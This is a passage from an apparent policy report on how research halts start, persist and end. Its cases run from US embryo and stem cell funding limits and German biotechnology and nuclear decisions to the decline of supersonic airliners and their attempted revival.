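The chance for federal funding of embryo research was brief. In 1994 an NIH panel recommended rules for the research, and the NIH director's advisory committee endorsed them. Within hours, President Clinton rejected one recommendation and ordered NIH not to fund the creation of embryos for research. Republicans had won control of Congress a month earlier, and the new Congress attached a condition, or rider, to NIH's 1996 budget. The rider barred NIH from funding research that created or destroyed human embryos, or that put them at more risk than the rules allowed for fetuses.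 An attempt to remove it failed in July 1996.

The rider expires with each annual budget, but Congress has renewed it for decades. Supporters only need to copy the old wording into a spending bill that the government needs anyway, while opponents have to persuade Congress to remove it.

A rider can also restrict research that did not exist when it passed. In 1997 scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. *Legal and Policy Considerations*, a chapter of the National Bioethics Advisory Commission's report on cloning, concluded that the rider and Clinton's order already ruled out nearly all federal funding for research to perfect human cloning. The rider later constrained federal funding for embryonic stem cell research too.

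Private clinics continued to treat patients and carry out research despite these restrictions, using fees and donations, so the country kept the ability to do IVF. But the government lost its influence over how clinics did it. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found that refusing to fund the research had removed the government's most direct way to prevent unacceptable practices. A 1992 law required clinics to report their success rates and asked the health department to design a model inspection programme for states. The law gave patients more information, but it did not replace the ethical review that comes with a federal grant.

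The loss to science is harder to measure. Patients' fees are more likely to fund research that raises pregnancy rates than basic research on how embryos develop. The lack of federal money therefore probably delayed knowledge about early human development more than fertility treatment.

### Germany's nuclear moratorium

Germany's nuclear moratorium applied to reactors, not research, but it became a permanent exit from nuclear power within months. In March 2011, three days after the Fukushima accident began, Chancellor Angela Merkel announced a three-month moratorium on a recent law that had extended reactors' working lives. The government also ordered the seven oldest plants to shut down while experts reviewed safety. An eighth was already out of service.

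The reviews finished on time. A technical commission found no reason to close all the plants at once, while an ethics commission recommended that Germany give up nuclear power within a decade. At the end of June parliament voted to keep the eight reactors closed and to shut the other nine in stages by the end of 2022. The last three closed in April 2023, after a short extension during an energy crisis. A German court later ruled that the original order to shut the Biblis plant was unlawful, but by then parliament had withdrawn the plant's right to operate.

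The moratorium probably sped up Germany's nuclear exit, because the oldest reactors were already off when parliament voted and keeping them closed took less effort than restarting them. But it was not the main cause, since Germany had already passed a phase-out law in 2002 and the 2010 extension that Merkel suspended had been unpopular. The moratorium gave her government time to return to a policy that much of the public already wanted.

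### What makes a halt end

The table compares how long several halts lasted with what would have happened if officials or scientists had taken no further action.

| Halt | Planned end | If nobody acted | Actual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | An international meeting | Scientists could resume | 7 months |
| Bird flu experiments, 2012 | After 60 days | Scientists could resume | 1 year |
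| German reactors, 2011 | After three months | Owners could seek to restart | Permanent |
| US gain-of-function funding, 2014 | Adoption of a new policy | Funding stayed off | 38 months |
| US funding for IVF research, 1980 | Approval by a review board | Funding stayed off | 13 years |
| US funding for embryo research, 1996 | End of the budget year | Funding could resume | Decades, through annual renewals |
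| US gain-of-function funding, 2025 | New guidance and a review body | Funding stays off | Apparently still in force in December 2026 |

A fixed expiry date helps prevent a halt from continuing through neglect. If the IVF rule had expired when its review board closed, officials would have had to defend a new ban in public or let the research resume. The date has to apply to the halt itself. Trump's 2025 order set a deadline only for writing the new policy, so when officials missed it, the suspension continued.

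Expiry dates are much less likely to end a restriction when a majority wants to keep it. The embryo rider and the German moratorium both had expiry dates, but politicians kept the restrictions in place. Seven cases are too few to show how often this happens, particularly since people remember the moratoria that caused the most trouble.

The history of gene therapy suggests that a working review body can matter more than an end date. In 1980, the year the Ethics Advisory Board closed, a Los Angeles physician named Martin Cline put recombinant DNA into two patients in violation of federal rules. A month earlier, religious leaders had written to President Jimmy Carter to warn about genetic engineering. A long ban could have followed, but NIH already had a committee for recombinant DNA. The committee set up a group to review gene therapy in 1984, published the questions applicants would have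 to answer, and had considered 149 proposals by December 1996.

Gene therapy differed from IVF research in other ways, especially because it did not involve the politics of abortion. But researchers who wanted to try it in the 1980s knew where to send a proposal, while those seeking federal money for IVF had nowhere to apply. A review body needs its own budget and either the power to approve work or at least a right to a prompt answer from the official who decides.

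Governments could go further and let a project proceed if its reviewers miss a deadline. The 2026 gain-of-function policy asks the new body to decide within 90 days where practicable, but the project must still wait if the decision is late. This caution makes sense for research that might start a pandemic. However, a slow or missing committee can then stop the research indefinitely, so the government has to keep the committee funded and staffed for as long as the halt lasts.

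## When restricted research moves to another country

A long halt gives researchers time to look for a country without one. Critics often warn that restrictions will only push the work abroad, where others will benefit and may take fewer precautions. This claim is hard to test because "moving abroad" can mean four things. Scientists may emigrate, companies may build elsewhere, or researchers may stay at home while foreign colleagues do the restricted step. In the fourth case, nothing moves, and foreign rivals continue work they had already begun.

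| What happens | Evidence that would show it | What the restricting country keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists emigrate | More changes of address than among scientists in unrestricted fields | Equipment and documents, but not the emigrants' skill |
| Companies build elsewhere | Investment records, and company papers that explain the choice of site | Ownership and profits, but little practical experience |
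| Foreign colleagues do the restricted step | More joint papers with countries that allow the work | Contact with the field and skill in the permitted steps |
| Rivals continue | Foreign output that follows its earlier trend | Whatever its own scientists retain |

All of this evidence needs a baseline for comparison, because science was becoming more international anyway. Some moves also leave little trace because the researchers soon go home, as the Harvard group did after a month at Porton Down.

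### The American limit on stem cell funding

The best-measured case concerns human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998. Isolating them normally destroys an embryo. The budget rider barred federal agencies from funding such work, so Thomson used money from a company called Geron. In 2000 NIH offered to fund research on cells that others had isolated with private money, but the new Bush administration put the grants on hold.

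On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced a compromise under which NIH could fund research on existing cell lines (cultures that keep renewing themselves), but not on any created later. State and private funders could still support both. Bush said that more than sixty lines would qualify, but five years later only 21 did. Researchers had grown all of them on mouse cells, which made them harder to use in medicine. The limit lasted until March 2009.

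Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how far Bush's policy set American research back. They took 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells from a 2001 NIH list and counted how many papers cited them each year. For comparison, they did the same with about fifty founding papers on RNA interference, a method of silencing genes. American scientists had pioneered both fields in 1998, but the policy affected only stem cell research.

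In simplified form, they calculated

*R* = (US stem cell citations / foreign stem cell citations) ÷ (US RNA interference citations / foreign RNA interference citations)

and compared it with its level before 2001. If American science was losing ground generally, both fractions would fall and *R* would stay the same. If *R* fell to 0.41 of its earlier level, American stem cell research would be 59% below what the comparison predicted. The full model also adjusted for the year and for the age of each founding paper.

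| Years | US output relative to prediction |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% lower |
| 2002–2003 | 59% lower |
| 2004–2007 | 29% lower |

By 2007 the gap in annual output was too small to distinguish from zero, but the work missed in earlier years had not been made up. If each year counts equally, the shortfalls add up to nearly three years of predicted American output.

The 25 leading research universities fell behind in 2002 and 2003 and then recovered almost completely, whereas other American institutions recovered only in part. Papers with both American and foreign authors dipped in 2001 but not afterwards, while papers by Americans alone declined most. This suggests that scientists at rich universities or with foreign partners found ways to continue.

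Furman and colleagues estimated that a project took six months to a year to reach publication, so a policy announced in August 2001 can explain little of that year's fall. They attributed the fall to uncertainty after the 2000 election, which is plausible but hard to prove. Their measure is relative, so part of the gap could reflect foreign laboratories doing more, and it cannot show how much the world as a whole lost.

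Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, counted papers on human embryonic stem cells and concluded that the policy had no significant overall effect. American scientists contributed to 34% of the papers published between 1999 and 2010, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Vakili and colleagues also found that the United States lagged in the early 2000s, but researchers worldwide published only 42 papers on these cells in the first five years, so an early shortfall barely changes the total for the decade. They cite a study by Moon and Cho, who found that American scientists fell behind in creating new cell lines, the work the policy targeted.

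Countries that restricted the research itself did much worse. Vakili and colleagues grouped ten such countries, including Germany, Japan and France. Together they produced 11% of the papers on human embryonic stem cells, but 25% of those on RNA interference and 28% of those on other stem cells. The difference suggests that a funding limit is much easier to get round than a legal restriction, though attitudes to embryo research may explain some of it.

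### How many stem cell scientists left

The most famous emigrant was Roger Pedersen, who left the University of California, San Francisco, for Britain in 2001. He had decided to go before Bush announced the policy, but he blamed his move on political uncertainty about his research.

In *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*, Levine (2006) found that about 34% of American stem cell laboratory heads said they were likely to leave their institution within three to four years, compared with 21% in less controversial fields. Those in states with restrictive laws were especially inclined to leave. In a related article, which California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006) quotes, Levine reported that stem cell laboratory heads were 5.3 times as likely as others to have received a job offer from abroad in the past year.

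But scientists who received offers did not necessarily move, and only about a third of the stem cell scientists Levine contacted answered the survey. Those thinking of leaving may have been more likely to reply. Judging by the addresses on their papers, researchers who worked on human embryonic stem cells moved abroad more often in 2003, but the increase was small enough to be due to chance and soon disappeared. Among those who moved to a new city, the share choosing California rose from about 5% in 2003 to 12% in 2006, then fell back.

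### State money, private money and reprogrammed cells

California had become attractive because its voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research in November 2004. Lawsuits held up the money, and the state awarded its first grants only in April 2006. New Jersey had awarded the first state grants for this research a few months earlier. American output began to recover in 2004, so state funding cannot have started the recovery, though it probably helped sustain it.

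Private donors moved faster, and the stem cell institute Harvard set up in 2004 had raised about $50 million by 2006. But scientists had to keep privately funded work on newer cell lines separate from anything the federal government paid for. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in California told The Scientist, in *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, that he was limiting his work in the field because it took time and resources from other projects.

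State funding also moved research within the United States. Vakili and colleagues found that from about 2007 publications kept rising in the states that had funded the work early and fell in those that never did. California accounted for 30% of American papers on the cells. A scientist in a state without funding could therefore fall behind even as research recovered nationally.

In 2006 Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka, at Kyoto University in Japan, reprogrammed specialised mouse cells into a state much like that of embryonic stem cells, without using embryos. The following year Yamanaka's and Thomson's groups each did the same with human cells. This work is a clear case of diversion, but it came too late to explain why American research began to recover in 2004.

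Reprogrammed cells, the permitted alternative to embryonic stem cells, depended on the controversial research. Takahashi and Yamanaka chose which genes to test largely because of what biologists had learned from embryonic stem cells, and researchers still needed those cells to judge the quality of the reprogrammed ones. If every country had stopped work on embryonic stem cells in the 1990s, the alternative might have taken longer to find.

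### Hoechst's insulin plant

Companies have more to move than scientists do. Hoechst, a German chemical and drug company, wanted to make human insulin in genetically engineered bacteria at its site in Frankfurt. American regulators had approved Eli Lilly's version in 1982 after five months, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Happy 43rd birthday, GMO insulin* (2025). Hoechst needed permission for a factory, but Germany had no binding rules for that kind.

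The Green Party, which opposed genetic engineering, joined the government of the state of Hesse in 1985 and temporarily blocked the building permits. Bain reported in *New Biotech Lab To Give BASF U.S. Presence* that a nearly completed $38 million facility stood idle from 1987. The authorities approved the next stage of the project but ordered a delay after several hundred citizens objected, a reversal that Hoechst's chairman called "terrifying" and "ridiculous" in The Scientist's *Biotech Plant Draws Fire in Germany*.

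In November 1989 a court in Kassel ordered Hoechst to stop building a plant that would make insulin using gene technology. The Los Angeles Times' *W. German Gene Plant Blocked* quotes the ruling that nobody could build or run such a plant until parliament specifically allowed gene technology. The court based its ban on the absence of a law. Neither parliament nor any regulator had decided that making insulin this way was too dangerous.

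Parliament passed the Genetic Engineering Act in 1990. The act gave Hoechst a legal route to a permit, though many companies remember it as a restriction. A 1993 revision made approvals simpler and faster. Hoechst received permission in 1994 for a plant costing $66.8 million, more than two years after applying, according to The Pharma Letter's *HOECHST GO-AHEAD FOR GENTECH PLANT* (1994). Production began in the late 1990s, more than fifteen years after Lilly's insulin won approval.

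German patients did not have to wait that long. Dolata (1994), in *Internationales Innovationsmanagement*, reports that Germany had approved 176 genetically engineered medicines by early 1993, counting every dose and form separately, and that 60 of these were insulin. Most of the products came from foreign companies, or from German companies that sold them or made them under licence. Germany had therefore lost years of manufacturing experience, but its patients could still get the drug.

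### German biotechnology before and after the laws

Other German companies were investing in the United States by then. In 1988 BASF chose Massachusetts for a $100 million research centre, and Bayer set up biotechnology operations in California and Connecticut. The same year, Hoechst decided to make its future biotechnology investments outside Germany.

These decisions came before the 1990 Act, so the Act cannot have caused them. Peter Moesta, who ran BASF's American venture, blamed the "nasty situation" in German public opinion as well as the law, according to the BioWorld journalist Leff. The years of uncertainty before the Act probably did more damage than the Act itself, because a company can plan around a strict rule more easily than around a permit that officials may withdraw.

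The extent of the move abroad is disputed, even within one book. In the foreword to Silvia's collection *Reversal of Fortune* (1999), the editors say that the Act stunted the industry and that thousands of entrepreneurs left. But in a later chapter, Arthur Daemmrich finds little sign of such departures in investment figures. German investment in American chemicals, a category that includes drugs, held steady at about $2 billion a year through the 1980s and grew mainly after 1992, when Germany was already relaxing its rules.

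Daemmrich's figures count against the more dramatic claims, but they are too broad to rule out a smaller shift. The cost of BASF's new centre, spread over several years, would hardly show in a flow of $2 billion a year. Dolata also raised the possibility that large companies were spreading their research around the world anyway and went to the United States for its expertise.

A study of six large German drug companies suggests that both politics and company structure affected how well they did in biotechnology. Kellogg Insight's *The Fall of German Biotech* (2011) describes how Klaus Weber, Hayagreeva Rao and L.G. Thomas read internal company documents and interviewed people who had been executives, scientists and activists in the 1980s. In companies that also made chemicals and consumer goods, managers who doubted biotechnology could point to the protests and argue for safer investments.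 Two companies that concentrated on drugs, Boehringer Mannheim and Boehringer Ingelheim, had no such alternative and did better in biotechnology despite facing the same public.

Weber and his co-authors also found that moving abroad slowed new products because it separated the new biotechnology units from colleagues at home who knew how to develop and sell drugs. So a company can lose some of its capability even if it continues its project abroad.

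Germany's biotechnology industry grew quickly after the 1993 revision. Horst Domdey, a biochemist who left a Munich professorship to start a company, reports in Silvia's collection that the number of firms was almost doubling each year. By 1998 Germany had 173 firms that did their own research, compared with about 1,270 in the United States, and the German firms were mostly younger and smaller. By 2011 Germany had 552 dedicated biotechnology firms with about 16,300 employees, according to *Dt. Biotechnologie Report 2012*.

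Looser rules were only part of the reason. The federal government ran a competition that rewarded regions for supporting biotechnology, and public banks could lend a new company twice what it had raised from private investors. Money had been scarce before. Domdey recalled that when he started his company, Munich had two venture capital firms, each making one biotechnology deal a year. *National institutional frameworks and high technology* (Casper, 1999) attributes the industry's earlier weakness to this kind of capital shortage, as well as to rigid careers and poor incentives within firms. German biotechnology would probably have trailed the American industry in the 1980s even if Hoechst had received its permit at once.

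### The secret Soviet programme

Germany's rivals worked openly, but a country can also continue restricted research in secret. In the early 1970s Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading Soviet biochemist, helped persuade his government to use the new molecular biology for biological weapons. The government set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories whose civilian products, such as vaccines, were a cover for military work.

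The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, a 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons. The treaty came into force in March 1975, a month after scientists at Asilomar, including some from the Soviet Union, debated the safety of recombinant DNA. As that debate continued in the West, Biopreparat, a Soviet agency that secretly developed biological weapons, expanded and eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

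Western governments had suspicions about the programme but learned how large it was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme and ordered it to stop.

Soviet leaders had committed themselves to this work before Western biologists paused anything, so the recombinant DNA moratorium did not push it to the Soviet Union. But the Soviet case shows how little outsiders may know about who is continuing restricted research. For about fifteen years, a count of foreign papers or companies would have missed most of the programme.

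It is less clear that Soviet scientists gained much from the Western pause. Soviet genetics was recovering from decades of official suppression under Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected the science and kept his influence until the mid-1960s. Soviet laboratories were short of good enzymes and instruments and relied heavily on published Western methods. A long Western halt might therefore have slowed them too, although seven months was probably too short to make much difference.

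### Whether a halt works if others continue

A halt in one country slows a field even if other countries carry on, unless they can replace all the work that stopped. Suppose a field advances one step a year worldwide, with 0.6 of a step coming from the leading country and 0.4 from everyone else. The leader then stops for two years.

| What the other countries do | Steps the world gains in two years | Steps behind where it would have been |
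|---|---|---|
| Continue as before | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Lose half their progress, because it relied on the leader's new results | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Double their efforts to take the lead | 1.6 | 0.4 |

A halt by one country therefore delays global research most when that country is far ahead and others depend on its discoveries, and least when capable rivals see an opportunity. Some rivals saw one in stem cell research, where laboratories in Israel, Australia, Singapore and Britain already had the necessary skills. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in which scientists in China, India and Brazil said that American reluctance had given them a chance to make a difference.

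Rivals can also use what the leader has already published, as Chinese engineers later did with an American reactor design. A halt can stop new results from appearing, but it cannot withdraw published ones. The leader's scientists may also teach foreign colleagues through joint projects, so a halt that encourages collaboration abroad may strengthen the countries it was supposed to leave behind.

Governments can easily misjudge their rivals' abilities. Levine noted that fears of American decline often resurfaced when foreign teams announced advances in stem cell research. Yet *An international gap in human ES cell research* (2006) mentions that the journal retracted two of the field's most celebrated papers, from a South Korean group, after they turned out to be fraudulent. In the Soviet case, Western governments made the opposite mistake and underestimated a programme they could not see.

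Whether continued work abroad defeats a halt also depends on the halt's purpose. The biologists who paused recombinant DNA experiments wanted to prevent accidents in their own laboratories, and Biopreparat did not make those laboratories any less safe. Bush wanted to keep federal money from encouraging the destruction of embryos, which he could do even if scientists in Britain carried on. But a single capable country can defeat a halt meant to keep a dangerous technology from existing anywhere.

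## Why supersonic airliners disappeared and what is needed to restart them

No airline has carried passengers at supersonic speed since 2003, so in this case no foreign rival kept the work going. The science survived, as air forces have kept flying faster than sound and NASA has kept studying supersonic flight. Yet no manufacturer has a supersonic airliner to sell, and the company closest to building one has been working on it since 2014.

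In 1971 the US Congress cancelled a programme to develop a supersonic airliner, and two years later the American aviation regulator banned civil supersonic flight over land. Neither decision stopped anyone from studying or building such aircraft, and nobody imposed a moratorium on supersonic research.

### The first generation

Britain and France agreed in November 1962 to develop Concorde together. In June 1963 President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would build a supersonic airliner, and the Soviet government approved the Tupolev Tu-144 a month later.

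The American design, the Boeing 2707, was the most ambitious of the three because it was supposed to carry at least 250 people at 2.7 times the speed of sound (Mach 2.7). Fast aircraft get hot because they compress the air in front of them. Where the air comes to rest against the aircraft, its temperature is roughly

*T*₀ = *T* × (1 + 0.2*M*²)

where *T* is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvin and *M* is the Mach number. At cruising height the air is at about 217 K, or −56°C. An ordinary airliner at Mach 0.85 warms it to −25°C. For Concorde, at Mach 2, the figure was about 117°C, which aluminium alloys could just tolerate. At Mach 2.7 it is 260°C, so Boeing had to use titanium, which is expensive and hard to work.

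Boeing also began with wings that swung back in flight, found the mechanism too heavy and switched to a fixed wing in 1968. It was building its first two prototypes in March 1971, when the Senate voted 51 to 46 to end government funding. The government had spent about $1 billion (around $8 billion in today's money), and airlines had reserved more than 100 aircraft.

Restarting was already expensive two months later. The House of Representatives voted in May to revive the programme, but Boeing's chairman, William Allen, said this would cost between $500 million and $1 billion, and the Senate refused. Allen's figure may have been partly a bargaining position, but Boeing was laying off staff across the company and had little other work to keep the team together.

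| Aircraft | Work began | First flight | Passenger service | Number built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concorde | 1962 | March 1969 | January 1976 to October 2003 | 20, of which 14 entered airline service |
| Tu-144 | 1963 | December 1968 | November 1977 to June 1978 | 16 |
| Boeing 2707 | 1963 | Never | Never | None |

Concorde's first passengers flew from Paris to Rio de Janeiro and from London to Bahrain on 21 January 1976 (Norris, 2026, *Boom Supersonic Engine Work Speeds Up After AI Boost*). By then the British and French governments had spent about £1.1 billion on development, which they had originally estimated would cost under £200 million.

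The Tu-144 briefly carried passengers faster than sound, although National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn’t End With Concorde. It’s (Quietly) Coming Back* (2026) calls Concorde the only passenger jet to fly that fast. The Tu-144 made 55 scheduled passenger flights between Moscow and Alma-Ata, now Almaty in Kazakhstan. Aeroflot, the state airline, withdrew it from passenger service days after a new version crashed on a test flight.

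### Why airlines bought so few

Concorde's main economic problem was its fuel consumption. Flying faster than sound creates shock waves, which take energy to produce, so an aircraft meets far more drag for the same lift. At cruising speed, Concorde produced about seven units of lift for each unit of drag, compared with about seventeen for a Boeing 747. On an Atlantic crossing, it burned about as much fuel as a 747 carrying roughly four times as many people.

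Tickets therefore had to cost more than first class, which left few customers. In the 1960s airlines had taken options on more than 70 Concordes, but only the British and French state airlines bought any. The development cost came to nearly £80 million per aircraft when spread over fourteen aircraft, more than three times what an airline would have paid for one. Taxpayers covered the difference. With that cost written off, British Airways later made an operating profit on its seven Concordes, so there was a market, but it was far too small to pay for a new design.

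Pan Am and TWA, then the leading American international airlines, gave up their Concorde options in January 1973. The American ban on overland supersonic flights took effect that April, and oil prices quadrupled over the following winter, so neither can have directly caused the airlines' decision. However, regulators had proposed the ban in 1970, and any airline considering a supersonic aircraft had to assume that it might not be able to fly one at full speed from New York to Los Angeles.

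The ban certainly made Concorde less useful. In 1979 and 1980 the American airline Braniff flew Concordes between Washington and Dallas, but had to keep them below the speed of sound. The trip took about as long as it did on an ordinary airliner, and the service lost money.

The Tu-144 had no such restriction and flew supersonic over land, mostly over thinly populated country, for an airline that did not have to make a profit. It still stayed in service for only seven months, because it was unreliable, burned a lot of fuel and was extremely loud in the cabin. Permission to fly supersonic over land was therefore not enough to save a poor aircraft, though it might have helped a good one more.

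Concorde stopped flying for commercial reasons. A crash near Paris in July 2000 killed 113 people, and the fleet stayed on the ground until November 2001. By then, demand for air travel had collapsed after the September 11 attacks. In 2003 Airbus, which had inherited responsibility for the design, decided to stop supporting it as maintenance costs rose. No airline could keep the aircraft certified as safe without the manufacturer's help.

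### A ban on speed

In 1964 the American government tested public tolerance of sonic booms by flying military jets over Oklahoma City, making 1,253 booms in six months. About a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could never learn to live with them. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned all civil flight above Mach 1, except for tests it had specifically authorised. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the proposal to repeal the ban, the agency's concern was the booms rather than the speed itself. Researchers could not identify a boom that people would accept, and nobody could reliably monitor or control booms.

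A speed limit was easy to enforce, but it gave manufacturers little reason to develop a quieter aircraft, because even a silent one would have been illegal. The FAA predicted in 1973 that supersonic flight without a boom on the ground might become possible, but it took 53 years to propose a rule that would allow it.

The FAA tried several times to update the noise rules in between. It asked for information on future supersonic aircraft in 1986 and proposed takeoff and landing limits in 1990, then withdrew them in 1994 because it wanted more research. It proposed new limits in 2020 but set them aside to work on an international standard. The agency had little reason to hurry because no airliner was waiting for approval, and manufacturers could not design an aircraft to meet a noise limit that had not been set.

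### What lapsed

Air forces kept building supersonic aircraft, and NASA worked on a large supersonic airliner through most of the 1990s. For that programme, NASA and Boeing paid Tupolev to bring a Tu-144 out of storage. The US and Russian governments announced the agreement in June 1994, the aircraft flew in November 1996, and it had made 27 research flights by 1999. Tupolev could no longer get the original engines, so it fitted engines from a supersonic bomber. Restoring one existing aircraft thus took about two and a half years, with many of its builders still available and bomber engines that could replace the originals.

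| Part of the capability | What happened to it after the first generation |
|---|---|
| Aerodynamics | Improved, as computers took over much of the work of wind tunnels |
| Test data | Survived in reports and archives |
| Materials | Improved, especially carbon-fibre composites |
| Military engines and airframes | Remained in production |
| Engines for supersonic airliners | Lapsed |
| Suppliers of specialised parts | Moved to other products or closed |
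| Certification experience | Lapsed, as regulators had no new design to examine |
| Design and production staff | Retired or moved to other aircraft |

The old data are still useful. To decide how much noise to allow in 2026, the FAA used measurements of Concorde's booms in New England that another federal office published in 1980, and a later NASA study.

The skills of the people who built Concorde were less likely to survive. The last Concorde first flew in April 1979, so the production team had been idle for 24 years when the aircraft retired. At the rate of forgetting that Benkard estimated for Lockheed, a team with no related work would keep less than 1% of its experience after ten years. Airliner manufacturers did have related work building subsonic aircraft. That preserved general skills, such as running a production line or documenting a safety case, but not the experience of making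 an engine that can run at supersonic speed for hours on each of thousands of flights.

Neither available kind of engine suits this job. Modern airliner engines save fuel by using a very wide fan, which causes too much drag at supersonic speed. Fighter engines are slim enough, but fighters usually fly supersonic only in short bursts, and air forces accept noise and frequent overhauls that an airline could not. Heat is also a problem. By the formula above, air enters an engine at about 69°C at Mach 1.7, over 90°C warmer than on an ordinary airliner, and the compressor then heats it much more. Parts that face such temperatures only during takeoff on an ordinary airliner must withstand them for most of a supersonic flight.

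Britain, France and the Soviet Union could once build supersonic airliners but lost the ability. The United States never had it, so the American companies now trying to restart the field are partly rebuilding a capability that existed abroad and partly finishing work that Boeing left undone.

### The restart

Boom Supersonic, founded in Colorado in 2014, wants to build Overture, an airliner for 60–80 passengers that would cruise at Mach 1.7. It first built a small demonstrator, the XB-1, which it had hoped to fly in 2017 but did not fly until March 2024. The XB-1 passed the speed of sound on 28 January 2025. Two weeks later the company showed that the aircraft could do this without an audible boom reaching the ground.

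The technique, called Mach cutoff, works because sound travels faster in warm air, and air is usually warmer near the ground. A shock wave heading down from an aircraft that is only slightly supersonic therefore bends upwards and can miss the ground. The right speed depends on the altitude and the weather, so a pilot needs good forecasts and instruments. That speed is also much lower than Mach 1.7. According to Aerospace America, Boom aims for Overture to fly up to 50% faster than today's airliners over land and twice as fast over water.

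The XB-1 had three engines of a type General Electric designed for the military in the 1950s. They could power a demonstrator, but Overture needs an engine that airlines can afford to run. Rolls-Royce left the project in 2022, and General Electric, Safran and Pratt & Whitney declined to join, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). Boom Supersonic says that no existing engine would suit Overture, so it is developing its own, Symphony.

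In effect, Boom has had to become an engine manufacturer as well. In October 2026 it announced that it was setting up a foundry to cast turbine blades, each grown as a single metal crystal to resist heat. Other companies already cast such blades for ordinary jet engines, so the skill was never lost. Boom may have been unable to buy enough of them on acceptable terms.

Boom first ran the engine's core (the compressor, combustor and high-pressure turbine) on 21 November 2026. It had expected to do this early in the year. *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time* (Ryan, 2026) describes a test rig with about 2,000 sensors. The core ran on the second attempt, and Boom's founder, Blake Scholl, told Aviation Week that the team had put the odds of starting it that day below 50%. Boom plans to test a complete engine in mid-2027.

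Boom has orders and pre-orders for 130 aircraft, but one customer doubts the schedule. EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Scott Kirby, who runs United Airlines, said Overture would not be ready in 2029, Boom's target.

NASA has taken a different approach to noise with its X-59, which Lockheed Martin built. The plane's long, thin shape keeps its shock waves from merging, so people on the ground should hear a thump instead of a bang. It first flew in October 2025, about four years later than planned, and broke the sound barrier on 5 June 2026. By late October it had made 41 flights and reached Mach 1.53, according to Ryan's *NASA Takes Ownership of X-59 Supersonic Aircraft* (2026). NASA took ownership on 18 November. It will next measure the plane's sound, then fly it over several American communities and ask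 residents what they think of the sound.

### Lifting the ban

President Donald Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the overland ban on 6 June 2025. The agency published its proposal on 2 July 2026 and took comments until 17 August, according to Knobbe Martens' *Supersonic Flight Could Return to the U.S. Soon* (2026). The proposal would let aircraft fly faster than sound over land if the pressure of the boom at the surface stayed at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot, compared with nearly 2 for Concorde. An operator would have to convince the FAA that it could stay within the limit but would not need permission for each flight or route.

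The limit suits Mach cutoff better than the approach of NASA's X-59, which is shaped to soften its boom. The FAA thinks this shaping needs more research before airliners can rely on it, so the proposal would not allow a softened boom above 0.11. An international standard for such booms is not due until 2031.

Repealing the ban would not give manufacturers all the rules they need. The FAA has yet to set takeoff and landing noise limits for new supersonic aircraft, and it does not expect anyone to seek design approval based on this proposal alone. In June 2026 it planned to propose another rule before the end of the year. Trump's order gives it until June 2027 to finish the noise standards. Congress might force the change sooner. Tech Times' *NASA X-59 Supersonic Flight Imminent as Congress Moves to Lift 53-Year Ban* (2026) reports that the House has passed a bill to end the ban. The ban was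 apparently still in force in early December.

### Comparing the two generations

Concorde took just over 13 years from the treaty to its first passengers, and the Tu-144 took 14. Even if Boom meets its 2029 target, it will have taken 15. Restoring supersonic airliners is therefore taking at least as long as developing them did originally, despite better computers, better materials and the knowledge that a supersonic airliner can work.

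However, Boom has had much less money. It had raised roughly $700 million by the time the XB-1 flew, less than a tenth of what the American government spent, in today's money, on the Boeing 2707. Boom has estimated that Overture will cost at least $6 billion to develop. Boom has also done much less testing so far. Concorde flew more than 5,000 hours before it entered service, while the XB-1 made 13 short flights before Boom retired it.

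It would be wrong to attribute all of Boom's delays to skills the industry has forgotten, because subsonic airliners often take a long time to develop too. Boeing launched the 777X, an enlarged version of an aircraft it already made, in 2013 and had still not delivered one at the start of 2026. Lockheed Martin's X-59 was also years late, even though the company has built supersonic aircraft for decades.

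### Lost skill or missing demand

Most of the gap in service is due to a lack of demand. When airlines turned Concorde down in the 1970s, its designers and suppliers were still at work. The manufacturers had planned an improved version with quieter engines and a longer range, but dropped it because the first was not selling. In the 1990s Boeing had NASA funding and a flying Tu-144 for experiments. It concluded that it could not yet build an airliner that would meet the noise rules and make a profit, and NASA ended the programme in 1999.

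The engine makers' reluctance also looks commercial. When Rolls-Royce left Boom, it said supersonic airliners were not a priority. General Electric had already designed an engine for a supersonic business jet from Aerion, which closed in 2021 because it could not raise enough money to start production. So at least one large manufacturer was willing to attempt a civil supersonic engine while it had a customer.

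Boom has dealt with the shortage of demand by finding another market for the core of its Symphony engine. It will use the core in a 42-megawatt gas turbine that generates electricity for AI data centres, and it already has $1.2 billion in orders for the turbine, Aerospace America reports. Boom plans to deliver the first turbines in 2027, before any airline can buy a Symphony engine. Turbine sales should help pay for the engine, and running the turbines will show how well the core lasts, though conditions on the ground differ from those at 60,000 feet.

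Lost skill still matters because it makes trying again more expensive. If a manufacturer had kept making an engine for supersonic airliners, Boom could have bought it instead of building an engine company and a foundry. Its planned Overture airliner might then break even on fewer sales, so some of what looks like weak demand today is the cost of replacing lost capability.

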